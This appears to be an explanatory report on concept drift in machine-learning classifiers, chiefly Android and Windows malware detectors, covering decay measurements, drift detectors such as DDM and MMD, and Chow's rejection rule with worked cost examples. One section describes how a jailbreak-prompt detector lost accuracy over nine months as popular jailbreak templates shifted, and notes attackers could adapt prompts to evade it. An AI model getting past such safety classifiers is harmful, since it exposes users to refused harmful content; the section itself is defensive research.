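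| Detector | Cross-validation | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

Most of the loss came in the first two or three years, but the decline was not smooth. Drebin's AUT was 0.31 in the first quarter of 2017, rose to 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 and fell to 0.14 in the fourth quarter of that year. The data set has no shortage of apps at the end of 2018, so a lack of data does not explain the final drop.

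Missed malware caused most of the decline. Over the four years, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms. Its precision held steady for the first two years while its recall fell. This matches the example in which malware moves towards the harmless apps and crosses a fixed boundary.

Kan and colleagues effectively moved the boundary by changing the share of malware in the training data, which makes a classifier more or less likely to flag an app. Raising the share from 10% to 55% reduced Drebin's misses to 10,409 but increased its false alarms to 12,053, and its AUT rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. DeepDrebin gained slightly more, from 0.49 to 0.53, with a share of 20%. Because moving the boundary helped so little, drift had evidently changed which features separate the classes or made the classes harder to separate, and rebalancing the two kinds of error could not repair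 that.

A more complex model did not solve the problem either. In the original study by Pendlebury and colleagues, the neural network appeared to resist drift better than Drebin over two years of testing, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.58. This advantage disappeared over four years.

Newer malware gives similar results. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) compared their detector of the same name with three standard classifiers on two Android data sets. DRMD learns by reinforcement, with rewards for correct decisions and penalties for errors, both larger for malware and for more recent apps. They trained the detectors on the first year of each data set and tested them on the remaining years, using either 10,000 of Drebin's features or the 379 features of a system called Ramda. In the runs below, the detectors received no updates and could not reject any app.

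| Apps | Features | AUT of the best standard classifier | AUT of DRMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | Drebin | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 2014–2018 | Ramda | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 2021–2023 | Drebin | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 2021–2023 | Ramda | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The test on recent apps lasts two years instead of four, so the higher scores with Drebin's features do not mean that drift has slowed. In the first two years of their test on older apps, Kan and colleagues measured an AUT of 0.61 for Drebin and 0.64 for DeepDrebin, almost the same as the recent figures. McFadden and colleagues ran each configuration once, so small differences between detectors may be due to chance. On the recent apps, the choice of features makes a larger difference than the choice between DRMD and a standard classifier.

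### Why the severity varies

The choice of training year can change the result as much as the choice of detector, an effect Chow and colleagues call "temporal luck". They trained detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next, using the same 2014–2018 collection as Barbero and colleagues. Drebin's AUT was 0.71 after training on 2014, 0.75 on 2015, 0.63 on 2016 and 0.80 on 2017. MalScan, a detector that uses the pattern of function calls in an app, scored far lower than Drebin in the first two tests and somewhat lower in the third, but higher in the last, with 0.83. Researchers who used only the last split would have recommended the wrong detector for the other years. Chow and colleagues therefore propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUT over several training years.

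Results also depend on the data set. On APIGraph, Drebin's AUT in the same four tests was between 0.85 and 0.91. One reason for the difference is the number of antivirus products that must flag an app before researchers count it as malicious. APIGraph requires 15. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt it with a threshold of two, HCC's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77 overall and from 0.84 to 0.68 for the last 18 months. Malware that many products recognise is apparently easier to detect and stays so for longer. A strict threshold gives cleaner labels but removes some of the apps on which a detector decays most.

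Drift also varies between datasets when researchers update their detectors regularly. Herzog and colleagues found a severe monthly decline in F1 on the recent Hypercube apps, a mild one on Barbero's collection and none on APIGraph. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) compares ELSA, a collection of Android apps, with the Windows files of EMBER. It tracks how consistently features are associated with one class, and finds that drops in this consistency often accompany drops in F1. Both measures fluctuated more on ELSA. Kan and colleagues also found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps.

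A classifier can also fail on unfamiliar variants even when little time has passed. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification*, Tran, Said and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that represent an app as a network of function calls. These classifiers reach more than 94% accuracy on a standard benchmark, but their performance fell by up to 45% on variants missing from the training data. They split the data by malware type rather than date, so the result shows how sensitive the classifiers are to change but not how quickly malware changes.

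### Decay in detectors of jailbreak prompts

Classifiers also decay outside malware detection. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a language model into answering a harmful request it was trained to refuse. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's prompts and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

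This loss is much smaller than in the Android studies, but a service that receives many attacks would let through 27 times as many of them. The detector decayed even though it was built on a language model with broad knowledge of text. The model was Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, which Piet and colleagues had trained further for the task.

The exact speed is less certain because Piet and colleagues reconstructed the timing of most attacks in the data. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers sampled ten a day, favouring those with many votes or gaining them quickly, and inserted harmful requests into them. The drift therefore reflects the changing popularity of a few templates. The study also assumes that attackers do not adapt their prompts to the detector. Attackers who did might cause faster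 decay.

### Whether language models slow the decay

Some recent malware detectors use language models in another way, to interpret what a program does. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on BODMAS, a collection of Windows files from 2019 and 2020. Each file came with reports from sandboxes, isolated computers that run a suspicious program and record its actions, such as deleting files or starting processes.

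Saul and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the reports on 4,307 malicious files from the first month and asked it to write rules that recognise the suspicious behaviour. Of the 13,998 rules it produced, the researchers discarded any that flagged even one of 7,006 harmless files or failed other basic checks, which left 8,648. They then grouped rules with similar names so that duplicates would not count twice. If no rule matches a new file, the system treats the file as harmless. If rules from more than six groups match, it treats the file as malicious. If rules from one to six groups match, Gemini reads the report and decides.

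Trident takes a majority vote among these rules, Gemini's own classification and a conventional detector. The detector is an ensemble of decision trees that classifies a file without running it, using properties such as its size and the functions it imports. Saul and colleagues set up everything with the first month's data and tested it on the following 12 months. The F1 score of the decision trees fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's was 0.975 at both the start and the end. Over the year, Trident averaged 0.982. The decision trees averaged 0.966 without updates and 0.978 when the researchers retrained them every month with newly labelled files.

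The monthly miss rates show where the decision trees failed:

| | October 2019 | September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malware from new families | 3.4% | 15.1% |
| Decision trees, known families missed | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| Decision trees, new families missed | 50.3% | 27.0% |
| Rules with Gemini, known families missed | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Rules with Gemini, new families missed | 24.1% | 16.8% |

Saul and colleagues emphasise that the rules generalise better to new families, as they did in 11 of the 12 months. But known families contributed roughly four-fifths of the rise in the decision trees' overall miss rate, from about 5% to 17%, when each group's miss rate is weighted by its share. Either those families changed, or the ones that the trees handled badly became more common.

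Behavioural data alone do not explain the stability of the rules, because three conventional machine-learning models that used the same sandbox reports all lost performance in the second half of the year. Saul and colleagues suggest that Gemini's general knowledge helps it avoid accidental patterns. In another collection of sandbox reports, for example, the word "Spotify" appeared only in malware, so a statistical model would learn to treat it as a warning sign. A language model can recognise it as the name of a music service.

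The main weakness of the test is that Gemini's general knowledge may include the "future" malware, which would break Tesseract's first rule. Its training data extend to January 2025, more than four years after the last file in BODMAS. To check, Saul and colleagues collected malware that first appeared in 2026. A closely related model with the same cut-off date wrote rules from 4,307 of the files, and they tested these rules on the other 589. The rules caught 93.9%, close to the 94.2% that the original rules alone caught on BODMAS.

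This is good evidence that the method works on malware the model has never seen, but weaker evidence that the rules resist drift. The files used to write and test the rules came from the same year, and the check did not measure how the rules performed over successive months. It also included no new harmless files, so it could not measure whether false alarms increase as ordinary software changes. The strongest evidence of Trident's stability therefore still comes from a single year of old malware.

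The rules also depend on malware behaving maliciously in the sandbox. Most of the files they missed had short reports, often because the program had crashed or had detected the sandbox and hidden its behaviour. Saul and colleagues kept the decision trees in the vote because the trees can still process such files.

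## Detecting drift in a stream of data

Monthly retraining improved the decision trees in Saul and colleagues' test, but a fixed schedule wastes labels when the data hasn't changed and delays retraining when it has. A drift detector monitors a stream of inputs, judging many together, and raises an alarm when the stream seems to have changed, so that developers can retrain the classifier then. Some detectors track the classifier's error rate, which requires true labels, while others compare only the inputs.

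### Monitoring the error rate

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, describe a popular error-rate detector from 2004, the Drift Detection Method (DDM). The classifier labels each input as it arrives. When the true label becomes available, DDM records whether the classifier was right and updates p_t, the share of errors among the first t inputs. The standard deviation of this share is about

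s_t = √(p_t × (1 − p_t) / t)

While the data distribution stays the same, the classifier's error rate p_t should level off or fall, and its standard deviation s_t should shrink. DDM stores the values of p_t and s_t from when their sum was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p_t + s_t reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3s_min.

The warning helps to choose the data for retraining. *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data* (Wang and Abraham, 2015) proposes a detector that stores every labelled example from the warning onwards. If an alarm follows, it trains a new classifier on the stored examples, which probably come from the new distribution, and resets its statistics. If the statistics return to normal before an alarm, it cancels the warning.

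In the malware example, the error rate rose from 2.3% to 16.6% when malware began to look more like harmless apps. If the malware detector had made 230 errors on 10,000 apps before the change, s_min would be 0.15 percentage points, the warning level 2.60% and the alarm level 2.75%. If errors then arrived at exactly the new rate, the warning would come after about 100 more apps and the alarm after about 210. If the change had come after 100,000 apps, the alarm would have taken about 660 more, because a long record of good results dilutes the new errors. RDDM, a later variant, reacts sooner because it discards old results. Another drift detector, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and raises an alarm when the error rates in its older and newer parts differ too much.

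These counts begin when the labels arrive, which may be long after the apps do. At 1,000 apps a day with immediate labels, the alarm would come about five hours after the change. With the 30-day wait that Joyce and colleagues used for benign files, it would come 30 days later. In those 30 days the detector would misclassify about 5,000 apps, compared with 690 if nothing had changed, and the examples for retraining would already be a month old.

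Yu, Wang and Príncipe (*Request-and-Reverify*, 2018) call the assumption that labels are available immediately over-optimistic. Labels also cost money. Sethi and Kantardzic estimate that labelling 0.5% of the 500 million tweets posted each day would take 350 crowd workers and cost $50,000 a day.

Even when labels arrive promptly, the total error rate can hide a serious change. In Wang and Abraham's example, a classifier's recall falls from 0.75 to 0.25 while its error rate stays the same. This happens if 20 of 100 products are defective, and the classifier goes from 5 missed defects and 15 false alarms to 15 missed defects and 5 false alarms. DDM counts 20 errors both times. Wang and Abraham's detector instead monitors four rates: the share of each class that the classifier labels correctly, and the share of its predictions of each class that are correct.

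### Comparing two windows without labels

A detector that works without labels can compare a window of old inputs with a window of new ones. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. One of the best-known tests for data with many features uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a measure of similarity called a kernel. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is

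k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and researchers often base σ on the median distance between the inputs.

Let X and X′ be independent draws from the old distribution P, and Y and Y′ independent draws from the new distribution Q. As *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) defines it,

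MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)]

The first and last terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the middle term contains the average similarity between P and Q. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if P and Q are the same.

A detector has samples, not distributions, so it has to estimate these averages. For n old inputs x and m new inputs y, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the unbiased estimate

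1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i≠i′} k(x_i, x_i′) + 1/(m(m − 1)) × Σ_{j≠j′} k(y_j, y_j′) − 2/(nm) × Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j)

The first two sums leave out the similarity of each input to itself, which is always 1 and would inflate the estimate. Suppose the old window contains the scores 0 and 1, the new window contains 3 and 4, and σ is 2. The similarity within each window is 0.61, and the average similarity between the windows is 0.04. The estimate is 0.61 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.04, or about 1.1.

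The threshold for an alarm depends on how much the MMD varies by chance. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes the usual way to set it, a permutation test. The detector pools the two windows, splits the pool at random many times and computes the MMD for each split. If nothing has changed, the data are exchangeable, so the MMD of the real split should be similar to those of the random splits. At the 5% level, the detector raises an alarm when the real MMD is larger than about 95% of the random ones. Even without drift, about one comparison in 20 raises a false alarm, or about 18 a year for a daily test.

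A one-class model is an alternative to a two-sample test. It learns the region that contains most of the old inputs and treats everything outside it as an outlier. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) trains a one-class support vector machine (SVM) on one batch of apps and computes the ratio of outliers to inliers in that batch and in the next. If 5 of 50 apps are outliers in the first batch and 15 of 50 in the second, the ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.43. The detector raises an alarm if the difference between the two ratios exceeds a threshold. Unlike MMD, it can miss a change that rearranges inputs inside the region without changing the number of outliers.

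### Drift that is invisible without labels

Suppose one app in ten contains an advertising library that antivirus companies start to label malicious. Developers keep releasing the same kinds of apps, so P(x) is unchanged, but a detector trained on the old labels is now wrong about an additional 10% of apps.

The old and new inputs come from the same distribution, so the MMD between them is zero and no other test on the inputs can do better than chance, however large the windows. Monitoring the classifier's confidence doesn't help either, since a fixed classifier computes its confidence from x alone. But an error-rate detector would raise an alarm soon after the new labels arrived.

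Yu and colleagues observed this in an artificial data set called 4CR, in which the labels changed abruptly at four points while P(x) stayed the same. DDM and two other error-rate detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.98 out of 1 for how accurately and promptly they found these points. The test that used only the inputs found none of them. Yu and colleagues' own two detectors also failed, because they request labels only after a test on unlabelled data has raised an alarm.

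P(x) and P(y|x) usually change together, so a test that uses no labels may often detect a change in the labels indirectly, but it isn't guaranteed to.

A detector can avoid this blind spot by continuously requesting a few labels. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents one such detector, CDSeer. It groups recent inputs into clusters, has experts label a small sample from them, and spreads those labels to similar inputs. It then trains a second classifier on this data and uses a method such as DDM to monitor how often the two classifiers disagree. On data from the telecommunications company Ericsson, CDSeer needed 99% fewer labels than the best earlier method of its type, and the precision of its alarms was 57.1% higher. But the second classifier learns mostly from guessed labels, so some disagreements will reflect its own mistakes.

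### Drift that does no harm

Tests without labels can also raise alarms about changes that cause no additional errors. In the two-class example, suppose the mean score of the harmless apps moves from 0 to −3, farther from the boundary at 2, while the mean of the malicious apps stays at 4. The share of harmless apps misclassified as malicious drops from 2.3% to less than one in a million, and the overall error rate halves to 1.1%.

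With the classes equally common and σ again equal to 2, this change gives an MMD² of 0.22. If the harmless apps had moved to 3 instead, the MMD² would be the same, because the kernel depends only on distances and the unchanged malware cancels out. A test based on MMD therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, even though in the second the detector would flag 84% of harmless apps and have an overall error rate of 43%.

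Sethi and Kantardzic found the same problem with another measure, the Hellinger distance, which compares histograms of each feature. They moved artificial data by equal amounts, once away from a classifier's boundary and once towards it. The Hellinger distance was 0.58 both times, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rate of an SVM did not change when the data moved away from the boundary, but rose by five percentage points when the data moved towards it.

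A further test used six public data sets in which values had been swapped among the least informative quarter of the features in one class. The swaps hardly affected accuracy, but a detector based on the Hellinger distance raised at least one alarm in every data set, 12 in total, while a detector that tracked the error rate raised none.

A harmless change can still be a good reason to retrain. After the harmless apps move to −3, moving the boundary from 2 to the new optimum of 0.5 would reduce the error rate from 1.1% to about 0.02%. Whether the alarm is a nuisance depends on what the new labels cost and whether the current error rate is acceptable.

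To avoid irrelevant alarms, Sethi and Kantardzic propose a detector, MD3, that tracks the share of inputs in the classifier's margin, the region near the boundary where its decisions are uncertain. If that share changes enough, MD3 requests labels to check the classifier's accuracy, and it retrains the classifier only if accuracy has dropped. MD3 raised no alarm over the swapped features in any of the six data sets. On four data sets of spam, phishing and network attacks, it came within about three percentage points of the accuracy achieved with full error tracking, while using labels for only 5% to 19% of the inputs.

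However, MD3 can miss inputs that fall far on the wrong side of the boundary, where a classifier is confidently wrong. In one of Sethi and Kantardzic's artificial examples, the SVM's error rate rose by 50 percentage points while the share of inputs in the margin barely changed. They consider such drastic changes rare in practice. Yu and colleagues tested MD3 on four other artificial data sets and found it far less reliable than DDM, so MD3's good results may not extend to every kind of drift.

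### Retraining malware classifiers after an alarm

Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested whether drift alarms that don't use labels can reduce retraining. They used 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families, sorted each family by date and divided it into batches of 50. In each experiment, a classifier had to distinguish one family, which changed over time, from a fixed sample of another. The experiments covered 20 such pairs and four types of classifier.

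The researchers compared three scenarios. In the static scenario, the classifier learned from the first batch and never changed. In the periodic scenario, they trained a new classifier for every batch, using 30 of its apps for training and 20 for testing. In the drift-aware scenario, they retrained only after an alarm from the one-class SVM, MMD or mini-batch K-means, a fast method of grouping data into clusters.

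The K-means detector clusters each pair of neighbouring batches and uses the silhouette coefficient to measure how distinct the clusters are. An app's coefficient is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other apps in its cluster and b is its average distance to the apps in the nearest other cluster. The coefficient is close to 1 if the clusters are compact and far apart. The detector raises an alarm if the average coefficient changes by more than a threshold from one pair of batches to the next.

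The table gives the results for a small neural network, the most accurate of the four classifiers under periodic retraining.

| Scenario | Accuracy | Retrainings avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 82.5% | all |
| Periodic | 96.7% | none |
| Alarms from one-class SVM | 94.9% | over 65% |
| Alarms from mini-batch K-means | 94.8% | over 58% |
| Alarms from MMD | 93.8% | over 69% |

For a family with 99 batches, avoiding 65% of retrainings would mean retraining about 34 times instead of 98. The one-class SVM also ran fastest, because it needs retraining only after an alarm. Berruz Chungata and colleagues suggest that MMD reacts to any statistical change while the one-class SVM reacts more to changes that matter for classification, but they did not test this explanation.

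The study does not compare retraining after an alarm with retraining at regular but longer intervals. Retraining after every third batch would also avoid about two-thirds of the work, and it might be just as accurate. The results therefore show that less frequent retraining can be enough, but not that retraining after an alarm is better timed than retraining on a fixed schedule.

The gap between static and periodic training is probably also too large. The researchers had too few apps for a separate validation set, so they chose each classifier's settings by its accuracy on the test apps of its own batch. They call the results an upper bound and argue that the comparison is still fair because they tuned every scenario the same way. But periodic retraining gives every batch a classifier tuned to its own test apps, whereas the static classifier has this advantage only in the first batch.

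Real use would be harder in two further ways. The experiment assumes that labels for retraining are available immediately, but the alarms only reduce the number of labels needed, not the wait for them. The experiment also tests only distinguishing malware families from one another, not distinguishing malware from harmless apps.

### Comparing error-rate detectors

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* compares 15 detectors, most of which rely on true labels, on six artificial data streams and two real ones. Each artificial stream has 40,000 examples and three changes at known points. The real streams concern electricity prices and network attacks. After each alarm, the researchers retrained a simple classifier on recent examples. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. (This AUC is unrelated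 to the Area Under Time.)

Ensembles, which combine many classifiers and adjust them as data arrive, did best. On the artificial streams, an adaptive random forest had an average AUC of 0.94 for both sudden and gradual changes. The single detectors, paired with one decision tree, averaged 0.58 to 0.69 for sudden changes and about 0.6 for gradual ones. On the real streams, the best ensemble reached 0.88, and no single detector exceeded 0.78.

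These results are weak evidence about detection. The researchers knew when each artificial change occurred, but they did not report the detectors' delays or false alarm counts. On four of the six artificial streams, nearly all the single detectors left the classifier with an AUC close to 0.5, so even a perfectly timed alarm might not have helped. The ensembles also keep learning between alarms, which may explain much of their advantage. The scores on the real streams are also doubtful because the tables for two groups of detectors contain almost identical figures, including the same outlier of 0.38, which suggests a copying error. The more useful lesson for developers is that how a classifier adapts can matter more than which detector it uses.

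### Why an alarm is not enough to reject an input

A drift alarm for a stream is a sign that the classifier is ageing, but it does not identify which predictions to withhold. In the DDM example, the error rate after the change is 16.6%, so about five out of six decisions are still correct. Withholding every decision until retraining was complete would prevent 166 errors a day, but analysts would have to examine 1,000 apps a day, far more than the 80 that Barbero and colleagues give for an average company. The system would also have made about 35 errors before the alarm, even with immediate labels.

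Some errors never trigger an alarm. If a new family makes up one app in a thousand and the detector misses every member, the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points, too little to reach DDM's alarm level in the example. Most batches of 50 apps would contain no member of the family, so a test that compares batches would probably miss it too.

The one-class SVM classifies each app separately, but Berruz Chungata and colleagues reduce its outputs to one ratio per batch. To withhold a single prediction, a system needs a score for that input.

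## When refusing to decide costs less than deciding

Many classifiers already compute, for each input, the probability of the class they choose. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for using this probability to reject inputs. The rule depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection, and it assumes that the probabilities are correct.

### Chow's rule

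Suppose a correct decision costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. If c is 0.1, one error is as bad as ten rejections. Choosing class k for an input x is wrong with probability 1 − P(k|x), which is therefore also the expected cost of that choice. The cheapest class to choose is the most probable one, at an expected cost of 1 − max_k P(k|x). Rejection is cheaper still if c is less than this, so the rule is:

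reject x if max_k P(k|x) < 1 − c

A system that chooses the option with the lowest expected loss for each input also has the lowest total expected loss. With two classes, one always has a probability of at least 50%, so this rule never refuses to decide if the loss from refusing, c, is 0.5 or more, where an error has a loss of 1 and a correct decision has a loss of 0.

In the two-class malware example, the log-odds of malware are 4x − 8. With c = 0.1, the system rejects an app when neither class reaches a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. This happens when 4x − 8 is between −ln 9 and ln 9, or when the score x is between 1.45 and 2.55. That range contains 6.8% of apps, and rejecting them reduces errors from 2.3% to 0.5% of all apps. The total cost per 1,000 apps falls from 23 to 12.

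The classifier would have labeled about three-quarters of the rejected apps correctly. Rejecting them is still better than classifying them, because the two options are equally good when one rejected app in ten would have been mislabeled, and here the share is about one in four. At both ends of the rejection range the share is exactly one in ten, so with a wider range the classifier would reject apps it should label.

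The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed malicious app has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.2 and a rejection 0.1. The expected loss is then P(malicious|x) for calling an app harmless and 0.2 × P(harmless|x) for calling it malicious. Both exceed 0.1 only if the probability of malware is between 10% and 50%, which corresponds to scores from 1.45 to 2. The system should reject apps in that range and flag everything above it.

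### Coverage, selective risk and the risk-coverage curve

The exact value of c is often unknown, so researchers try a range of thresholds and measure coverage (the share of inputs accepted) and selective risk (the error rate among accepted inputs) at each one. With Chow's rule and c = 0.1, the example has a coverage of 93.2% and a selective risk of 0.54 / 93.2, or about 0.6%. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. The image classification paper *ShiftGuard* (2026) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener.

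The table shows three points on the example's curve before drift and the matching points after the mean malware score has fallen from 4 to 2.5. The detector and its probabilities stay the same.

| Reject if confidence is below | Coverage before | Selective risk before | Coverage after | Selective risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no rejection) | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 16.6% |
| 90% | 93% | 0.6% | 78% | 9.8% |
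| 99% | 80% | 0.1% | 56% | 4.5% |

The fall in coverage is a useful warning because it can be measured without labels. But the accepted decisions also become much less reliable, with selective risk rising about 17-fold at the 90% threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv, whose work *ShiftGuard* also describes, developed an algorithm that chooses a threshold and guarantees, with high probability, that selective risk stays below a chosen limit. Such a guarantee holds for new inputs only if they come from the same distribution as the examples used to set the threshold.

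*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with a perfect ranking, which would reject every error before any correct decision. Before drift, the example's detector classifies about 97.7% of apps correctly, so a perfect ranking would leave no errors at 93.2% coverage. Chow's rule leaves 0.6% errors because harmless and malicious apps can have the same score, and no rule based only on the score can separate them.

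The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If a detector's confidence is always too high, developers can rescale it, which makes it easier to choose a threshold for a given c but doesn't change the curve if the inputs stay in the same order. Rabanser and Papernot tested a common form of rescaling, which can change the order slightly, on three neural networks that sort images into 100 classes. The probabilities became more accurate, but the gap to the perfect ranking hardly changed. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks, which reorders the inputs more, reduced the gap most.

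### Ambiguous inputs and novel inputs

Chow's rule rejects an input if two or more classes fit it about equally well. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this ambiguity rejection. Novelty rejection instead applies to inputs unlike anything in the training data.

More training data may not remove ambiguity. The features may lack the information needed to separate the classes, or the classifier may be too simple, for example if it draws a straight boundary where a curved one is needed. Novel inputs can come from drift, broken sensors or deliberate attempts to mislead the classifier. They may still belong to a known class. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats that is then given a painting of one.

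A novel input can look unambiguous to a classifier. The malware detector assigns a malware probability close to 1 to an app with a score of 10, so Chow's rule labels it malware instead of rejecting it. A simple novelty rule would reject any score more than three standard deviations from both class means, that is, below −3 or above 7. Before drift, this rule would reject only about one app in 740, but it would reject nearly all members of a new class with scores around 10.

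However, the novelty rule would miss malware whose mean score had fallen to 2.5, because nearly all of those scores are close to one of the old means. Chow's rule would catch some of it. Neither rule would help if the mean fell to 0, because malware would then have the same scores as harmless apps.

The kinds of rejection a model can use depend on what it has learned. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that decision trees, support vector machines and ordinary neural networks learn how labels depend on inputs, so they normally support only ambiguity rejection. Models of P(x) alone, such as one-class SVMs, support only novelty rejection. A model of the joint distribution P(x, y) supports both, but it is hard to estimate when there are many features. A practical advantage of a novelty rule is that it can run as a separate filter in front of any existing classifier.

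### Chow's rule with outdated probabilities

After the mean malware score falls to 2.5, the detector still refuses to decide on scores between 1.45 and 2.55, a range that now contains 37% of malware. Another 14.7% scores below 1.45 and passes as harmless. If the detector had to decide every case, it would miss 30.9% of malware, so even the outdated rejection rule prevents about half of the misses. The table compares the rule's cost with that of the alternatives.

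| Detector after drift | Scores rejected | Errors per 1,000 apps | Rejections per 1,000 apps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated, no rejection | none | 166 | 0 | 166 |
| Retrained, no rejection | none | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Outdated, with Chow's rule | 1.45 to 2.55 | 76 | 220 | 98 |
| Retrained, with Chow's rule | 0.37 to 2.13 | 17 | 339 | 51 |

In this example, adding rejection to the old detector helps slightly more than retraining it without rejection. But the outdated rule costs almost twice as much as the correct one because it rejects the wrong apps. At a score of 1.4, the detector computes an 8% probability of malware and accepts the app as harmless, although the correct probability is now 59%. At a score of 2.5, it rejects the app because it computes a probability of only 88%. The correct probability is 96%, so flagging the app as malicious would cost less.

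*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) uses a similar pair of normal distributions to show that a single threshold may not be optimal if the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This would completely repair the rule in the drifted example. If the outdated detector rejected "harmless" verdicts below 99.85% confidence and "malicious" verdicts below 63%, it would reject exactly the scores from 0.37 to 2.13.

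Fumera and colleagues tested the idea on images of farmland, using two classifiers that had to tell apart crops such as carrots and potatoes. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at rejection rates of up to 20%. However, the comparison is biased towards separate thresholds because the researchers chose all the thresholds on the test data they used to measure accuracy. Under drift, finding the right thresholds also requires labelled examples from after the change, which a developer could use to retrain the classifier.

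### Three premises for rejecting drifted inputs

Since drift makes the classifier's probabilities unreliable, a system might instead reject inputs because they have drifted. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The classifier misclassifies drifted inputs more often than other inputs.
2. The system can recognise drifted inputs without their labels.
3. Rejecting a drifted input costs less than the expected error from deciding on it.

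Drift doesn't make errors more likely if inputs move away from the boundary, as when the mean score of harmless apps falls from 0 to −3. The novelty rule then rejects the half of these apps that score below −3, and analysts have to check them for no benefit. A new malware family can also be easy to classify if it resembles older ones, as WannaCry did.

A classifier cannot detect drift without labels if the inputs look the same as before. This happens when antivirus companies relabel an existing advertising library, or when new malware has the same features as harmless apps.

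*Certify or Refuse* (2026) excludes such cases by assumption. Its method uses labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new one to certify a limit on selective risk. The method requires P(y|x) to be the same in both distributions. It also sets a maximum for how much more common any kind of input can become, which rules out kinds of input that never occurred before.

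Rejecting drifted inputs may not be worthwhile, even if they are riskier and recognisable. Suppose the error rate is 1% on ordinary inputs and 5% on drifted ones. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c = 0.1, deciding on a drifted input has an expected cost of 0.05, which is less than the cost of rejecting it.

Chow's rule treats c as the full cost of a rejection, but the analysts who review rejected inputs also make mistakes. If they mislabel a share r of these inputs, each rejection costs c + r on average. Miller and colleagues simulated a reviewer who recognised 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files. If half of the rejected apps were malicious, this reviewer would mislabel 7.5% of all rejected apps. The cost of a rejection would rise from 0.1 to 0.175, and the system should reject only apps that it classifies with less than 82.5% confidence.

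### What a rejection costs

Kan and colleagues distinguish two costs of dealing with drift. The quarantine cost is the number of apps the classifier rejects, which someone then has to check. The labelling cost is the number of apps that developers label for retraining. When Kan and colleagues set their detectors to select 25% of the apps for labelling, the labelling cost was 50,355 apps over four years, or about 34 a day. The two can overlap, since a label that an analyst gives to a rejected app can also be used for retraining.

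Researchers often compare such numbers with the 80 apps a day that Barbero and colleagues give as an average company's review capacity. That figure comes from Miller and colleagues, who simulated human reviewers by revealing antivirus results from at least eight months after a file first appeared. They varied the number of reviews but did not measure any company's capacity. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, ten reviews a day raised the share of malware caught from 72% to 77%, and 80 a day raised it to 89%. More than about 80 a day brought little further improvement.

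The figure of 80 is therefore the point of diminishing returns for one detector on one sample of 1.1 million files. It also applies to reviews done for retraining, where one label can improve many later decisions. Each rejected app, however, needs its own review, so the work grows in proportion to the number of rejections.

Barbero and colleagues report an average of about 26 rejections a day, which seems manageable because their data set contains only about 140 apps a day. Miller and colleagues mention that an antivirus company can receive more than 300,000 files a day. With 80 reviews a day, such a company could reject only one file in 3,750.

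Limited capacity matters most when drift is severe. Of 1,000 apps a day, Chow's rule in the example rejects 68 before drift and 220 afterwards. To keep rejections to 80 a day, the system would have to lower its confidence threshold from 90% to about 69%. It would then make 128 errors a day instead of 76.

Rejection also delays legitimate users. Suppose malware makes up 10% of apps and the detector's probabilities reflect that. Before drift, Chow's rule with c = 0.1 would reject about 20 harmless apps and 16 malicious ones out of every 1,000. The developers of the harmless apps would have to wait for a decision, and c should account for that delay.

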